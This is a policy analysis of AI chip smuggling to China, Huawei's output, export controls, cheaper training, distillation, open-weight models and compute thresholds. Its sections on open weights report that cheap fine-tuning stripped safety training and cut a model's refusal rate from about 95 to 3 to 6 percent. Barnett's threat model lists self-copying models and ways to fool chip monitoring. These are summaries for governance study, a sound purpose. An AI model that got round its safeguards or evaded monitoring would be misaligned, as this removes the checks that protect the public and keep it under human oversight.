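Estimates of smuggling have risen quickly. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would reach China that year. Grunewald and Fist estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They simulated the two routes thousands of times, varying the number of front companies and the size of their orders. By their median estimate, smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the training computing power China acquired in 2024.

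Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 on two separate estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate customers. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. Their medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, though the two estimates may rely on some of the same cases.

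The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling is detected. 300,000 detected chips imply a total of 375,000 if the detection rate is 80 percent, or 3 million if it is 10 percent. Epoch AI treats both rates as plausible, then reduces the result because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave a much larger figure in December 2026, writing that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a newer Blackwell chip uses about 2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts is enough for roughly 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 Blackwells. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is between 1.1 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

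| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | About 100,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Published December 2026 | 750,000 to 1.1 million | 1.1 to 1.7 million |

If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers have brought more computing power into China than the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had acquired legally or from Chinese manufacturers by the end of 2025. The smuggled chips would equal 8 to 12 percent of the computing power in the United States then. The share would be smaller today, because American companies have bought far more chips in 2026 than in any earlier year.

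ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute from all sources, including chips that its companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is important to China, but it has not brought the country's total close to that of the United States.

### What trade records can and can't show

Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

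The mismatch shows that many servers reach China through other countries, which is legal for ordinary servers. The ratio is also a poor measure of volume. If Taiwan recorded $100 million in direct exports and China recorded $7.5 billion in imports, the ratio would be 75. It would double if direct exports fell to $50 million, even if no more servers reached China.

Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips, which would use well under the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate has to come from earlier years or from the firm's private sources, which outsiders can't check.

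*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the same price per server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 64,000 chips. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

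Trade records can overstate smuggling, because the customs category for servers includes machines without AI chips. They can also understate it, because a smuggler who declares servers as components keeps them out of that category. The records also don't show who ended up with the chips. That matters because 220,000 chips scattered among hundreds of small buyers would be much less worrying than the same number in a few large clusters. Some orders were small. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

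### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. In one, U.S. prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels.

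The Justice Department has also brought smaller cases. In March 2026 it accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted chips worth $170 million to China. That is more than $280,000 per chip, so the "chips" were probably whole servers. Singapore has charged three people in a case involving $390 million worth of servers, and Taiwanese prosecutors detained three people in May 2026 over chips that allegedly went to China through Japan.

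The second large case in Epoch AI's list is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 are in China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. C4ADS thinks some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

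Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the U.S. government was investigating Nvidia's customer Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to examine some of Megaspeed's chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

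Epoch AI thinks most of the missing chips were Blackwells, which came out in December 2024. If so, Megaspeed probably got most of them after Huang knew about the investigation. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and does not think Nvidia ever sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Senators also questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, who U.S. officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He said he had never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a spy.

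Huang told the committee that no company can stop smuggling on its own. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The senators also want to know what the government knew. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

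The law gives chip companies little reason to look hard for smugglers. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew what was happening. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement. As of May 2024, the bureau reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what its investigators can do in China.

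Better enforcement could still reduce smuggling considerably. A cloud company that imports 50,000 chips has buildings, lenders and suppliers that investigators can check, unlike a trader carrying chips in a suitcase. If the largest schemes supply most of the chips, stopping a few would make it much harder to build a frontier cluster in China, even if hundreds of small sellers stayed in business.

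### Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia in both the quality and number of its chips. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia.

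Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In the version with faster memory, the memory is about as fast as the H100's. If that version costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. It could therefore attract foreign buyers who mainly want to run finished models for customers. But Huawei can't yet make enough of the chips for China, let alone for export.

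Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with fast links, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans to ship a system with 8,192. Such large systems need good software to keep distant chips from waiting for one another, and Huawei's is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

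However, Huawei could matter for catastrophic risk without matching Nvidia. On paper, its 2026 output would be enough for about 30 clusters, each equivalent to 29,000 H100s and able to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The actual number would be lower because of defects and software problems, and because the chips will be divided among many customers. But if Chinese engineers can make large training runs work reliably on Huawei's Ascend chips, American controls won't prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, even while Nvidia makes 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

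### Factories, memory and lithography

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter with its best mass-production process. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer patterns. The extra exposures take longer and create more chances for defects. Huawei designed the Ascend 950 with smaller pieces of silicon than its previous chip, probably so that a defect would ruin less of each wafer.

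SMIC has plenty of these older machines, since Chinese companies bought roughly 230 of ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet systems from 2023 to 2025. For now, Huawei runs out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it runs out of processors. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in volume. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year.

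| Ascend chips expected in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory that isn't HBM |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 percent of these chips will use Chinese HBM. Without foreign HBM or the slower substitute, Huawei's output this year would be about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI splits that gap into two parts. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte:

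73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then, Epoch AI thinks Nvidia will have only 11 times as much HBM but will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease around 2028, but Huawei's weaker processors will then matter more. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

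SMIC can't easily close the processor gap without EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had secretly built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen and expected it to make working chips between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will be ready for production before 2030. ASML took about 13 years to get from its first prototypes to machines ready for production. Huawei also hopes to close the gap by stacking layers of transistors. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to do the same with much smaller transistors.

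### When China could stop depending on foreign chips

Futurum, a technology research firm, is more optimistic about China in *Escape Velocity*. It expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and for an advanced generation of HBM in 2028. The HBM forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's, and the processor forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. China could make an AI chip entirely from its own parts in 2028 and still produce only a hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia.

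Self-sufficiency figures can mislead for the same reason. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that China met 41 percent of its own demand for AI chips and would meet 86 percent by 2030. A country can raise that percentage by making more chips or by importing fewer.

Epoch AI also considers a case very favorable to China, in which the country's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold between 2026 and 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but about as much computing power as the whole United States had at the end of 2025. The American lead in computing power could therefore last well beyond 2030, but long before it ends, Washington could lose the ability to keep China from training a model of today's size.

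### Whether the controls speed up China's efforts

Nvidia argues that the controls are creating the competitor they are supposed to hold back. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, they have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research and engineers who will find and fix the problems in its software. Huang has said that Huawei "has got China covered" if the restrictions continue, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?*. He has also called China "nanoseconds behind" the United States, according to Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*. Nvidia would profit from selling more chips to China, but its argument still deserves an answer.

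There is some evidence that the controls have encouraged China's own chip industry. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Futurum estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that appeared in 2023 despite American restrictions. The phone is evidence for both sides, since Huawei went three years without new processors of its own before it found a way to have them made in China.

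Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Like Nvidia, he has a stake in the argument, since he served in the Biden administration, which introduced the controls. But Beijing already wanted an independent chip industry before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* dates China's plan to lead the world in AI to 2017.

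China's effort to build its own chip industry has grown since the U.S. controls began. CNAS puts the country's chip fund at close to $100 billion, nearly half of it from a single round in May 2024. Earlier rounds had also been growing, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was a response to the controls, but they probably made an existing program larger and more urgent.

Beijing has also turned down American chips it could have had. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and few orders came for the H200 after Washington began considering licenses for it in 2026. Looser controls would therefore not have restored Nvidia's old market share. Nvidia could reply that Beijing became this determined to avoid American chips only after Washington showed how easily it could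 cut off supplies.

The strongest reply to Nvidia is that although controls on chips give Huawei more customers, controls on chipmaking tools and HBM limit how many chips it can make for them. While memory is short, Huawei can probably sell every good chip it makes, so extra demand mostly raises its prices and profits. Huawei can spend those profits on better designs and software, but it can't buy an EUV machine from ASML. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western hardware, although it had strong reasons to switch.

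The controls have probably made China try harder to make its own chips while leaving it with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. The net effect could change around 2028 if CXMT's expansion succeeds, because Huawei could make many more chips to meet extra demand. The controls on chipmaking tools would then matter even more, and they depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments as well as Washington.

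## Cheaper training and freely downloadable models

Chip controls can keep a developer from training a dangerous model only while the training takes more chips than the developer can get. The number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better model designs, training methods and ways of choosing data. Once someone publishes a trained model's weights, others can download the model instead of training it themselves.

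### How fast training gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C FLOP to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A hundredfold fall would take about 2.6 years. Training the model in 100 days now takes 29,000 H100s, but would take about 4,800 in a year and 800 in two. A cluster of 800 could be mistaken for a supermarket in satellite images. It is also only slightly larger than the 760 or so H100s that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign data center without triggering the November rule.

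The true rate could be much lower or higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x per year. The table starts from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed in two years | H100s for a 100-day run then | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 2.6 years |
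| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 110 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty to stop superintelligence, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. That paper estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes training after pretraining, and fits a line through the models that reached a given test score with less compute than any earlier model.

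A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that most of the 60× estimate comes from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve, though it may still indicate how much less compute others need to match a model that was trained inefficiently.

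### Anthropic's training figures

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is unusually direct evidence, since labs normally keep such figures secret. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said some of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

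Training done after pretraining explains part of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because reinforcement learning had improved the later models. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. At that time, regulators could make a fair guess at a model's abilities from its pretraining compute alone.

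Kaplan's statement leaves out the most important number, how much compute it took to train the strongest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Mythos and Fable may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If only models trained with that much compute have the dangerous abilities, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would still catch them for now.

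Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June, and McCandlish wants rules to also consider a model's abilities. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, cutting the threshold by a factor of ten offsets about 15 months of progress.

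### What more chips still buy

Efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than all Chinese companies combined owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Some improvements also work better at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over its predecessor as training runs got bigger. A small developer may therefore gain less than the average figure suggests.

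The advantage in chips amounts to a delay. If a rival has 1/R of the leader's compute, and both learn of new methods at the same time, the rival can match one of the leader's models after

log(R) / log(g) years

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a twentieth of the compute used to train a leading model can match that model in about 20 months. The delay is 33 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 9 months if it improves sixtyfold. Software companies can use this time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The delay helps less with biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed quickly.

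Chip controls might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes this link in its model, so a slowdown in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms. McCandlish, however, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even without much larger training runs. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

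Running AI on a large scale takes many chips, even if the model was cheap to train. If one copy of a big model needs 16 H100s, a thousand copies need 16,000. Each copy can serve several AI agents at once, but a company that wanted a huge number of automated researchers, or a state that wanted to attack thousands of networks at the same time, would still need a large data center. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply. Control of chips therefore remains useful against dangers that require many copies of a model, but not against a small group with a single copy.

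### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer benefit from another company's chips without having them. It is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model, but American labs forbid competitors to distill their models.

The training itself can be very cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. If a model uses 40 billion weights at a time and learns from 10 billion tokens of answers, that comes to

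6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

A hundred H100s could do this in about 17 hours. The developer needs a competent model to start from, so distillation doesn't replace the expensive first stage of training. But it can supply skills that the original lab used a lot of compute to develop.

In September 2026, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation on an industrial scale. It describes millions of requests since late 2024, which yielded billions of tokens. The companies allegedly hid behind cloud services, resellers and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it saved them a lot of time and money. It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains, since the companies also publish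 methods of their own.

Export controls on chips don't stop distillation, because only text crosses the border. The U.S. government's leverage over distillation comes from American labs, which can check their customers and close suspicious accounts. A company that only copies stays behind the model it copies, but that may not matter much for catastrophic risk. The copy can have dangerous skills without the safeguards, especially if the original lab used separate classifiers to block harmful requests.

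### Training across many sites

Distributed training splits a training run between separate sites. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method reduces the data the sites have to exchange by letting each one update its own copy of the model many times before the changes are combined.

Reductions in the compute needed for training matter most for an agreement that leaves small clusters unmonitored. The proposed treaty to stop superintelligence would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 1,800 such clusters, which would be very hard to organize in secret. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the same capability would take about 50 clusters after two years. Efficiency gains and distributed training therefore weaken an agreement more together than either does alone.

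Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their computing power. Training takes several times as much memory as the weights occupy, because the chips also store information about how to adjust each weight. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. A cluster of 16 H100s, with about 1.3 terabytes of memory, could run one of these models but would struggle to train it in the usual way. Internet providers could also look for the regular bursts of data that distributed training sends between sites, though a skilled operator might disguise them. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups still publish research on distributed training, so any government that wants to use the technique can learn how.

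### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the control that remains after training. The developer can't withdraw the model, see what people ask it or close anyone's account. A user with suitable chips can also run the model without a cloud provider, which might have noticed misuse.

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it a little more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten carefully chosen examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The experiment worked on a closed model too, because OpenAI let customers train their own versions of it. But OpenAI can monitor or end that service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't stop people from training copies they have already downloaded.

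At least one open-weight model is now close to the frontier in its ability to build cyberattacks. In September 2026, an American lab reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release only five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Testers reduced the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

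Open weights also have benefits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips in one 2024 count, so a downloaded model may be the only one a government elsewhere can run and adapt for itself. It also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would push users toward foreign providers and black markets. This is a good argument for the many models that pose no catastrophic danger, but it is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

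### Chinese models inside American companies

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation that found Chinese open-weight models in use at American companies throughout the economy. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

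IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies that the committees studied. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the flagship model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer worked it out. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how many companies use these models.

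Federal power over frontier labs depends on customers having no alternative to those labs. If the government ordered American companies to delay or weaken a model, a customer could download a Chinese one and run it on an American server. Withholding chips from the Chinese developer wouldn't affect weights that Americans had already downloaded. American labs can also cite free alternatives to argue against strict rules, which could reduce their business without making the dangerous capability any harder to get.

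The U.S. government still has authority over the companies that use these models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to make companies list the models inside their products. DoorDash told the committees it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one would take up to six months. The government can enforce such rules against companies like Airbnb, but a criminal who has downloaded a model won't comply with a disclosure requirement.

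The chairmen also want an American open-weight program, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models. Such models could reduce dependence on China, the chairmen's main concern. They wouldn't reduce catastrophic risk by themselves, because the U.S. government can't recall an American model from the internet either.

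### Barnett's closing window

In his paper, Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should. He uses MIRI's draft treaty as his model of restraint. He identifies 15 ways to lose control, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
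|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Compute thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and longer running times | Distributed training; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and copy itself without people | None | None |
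| Politics | None | Dependence on AI; a more divided world | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, but the pattern is plausible. Governments can rebuild an inspection system or change their minds about a treaty, but they can't collect every copy of a file or make researchers forget a method.

For the same reason, Barnett thinks governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Deleting the model afterward isn't enough, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy survives. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, and the developer has reasons to keep one. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or do enough AI research to produce one that could. By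 that definition, a model could be dangerous even if it seemed harmless to the lab's customers.

He recommends that governments take five steps now:

- Find existing chips, put location tracking in new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- Keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
- Pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use.
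- Make labs report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers.
- Start exchanging information with China, such as the locations of major data centers.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, so it matters that most of these steps are fairly cheap and also useful for milder policies. The tracking proposal would be the hardest to get other countries to accept. He wants chips to stop working unless they can verify their location, which is close to the remote shutdown that foreign buyers fear.

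### Limits that don't depend on compute thresholds

A fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today and a treaty bans runs above 10^24. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the thousandfold margin lasts less than four years, and if it improves 60-fold, the margin lasts about 20 months. Barnett proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, but that means policing what scientists study, which would get much harder if AI systems did the research.

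OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A more efficient training method wouldn't get around such a limit, because the limit applies to the result. But Kaplan warns that developers might respond with more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Kaplan would combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building the next model.

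*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, and auditors would check the logs. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen concede their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could reduce the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a lab divides its compute.

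These methods would suit domestic rules for a few well-known labs better than a fixed threshold would, because regulators know where the labs are and can demand to see their records. Barnett says his monitoring scheme matters less to governments that can accept a lower level of assurance. His case for thresholds is stronger for a treaty between rivals, because inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists but may be able to find the chips needed to train it.

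A government could use a compute threshold to decide which developers to examine and capability tests to decide what those developers may release. As training became more efficient, it would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally capable models. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 FLOP within four years. Sixteen H100s can do a training run of that size in less than three weeks, so the rule would by then cover many universities and ordinary businesses.
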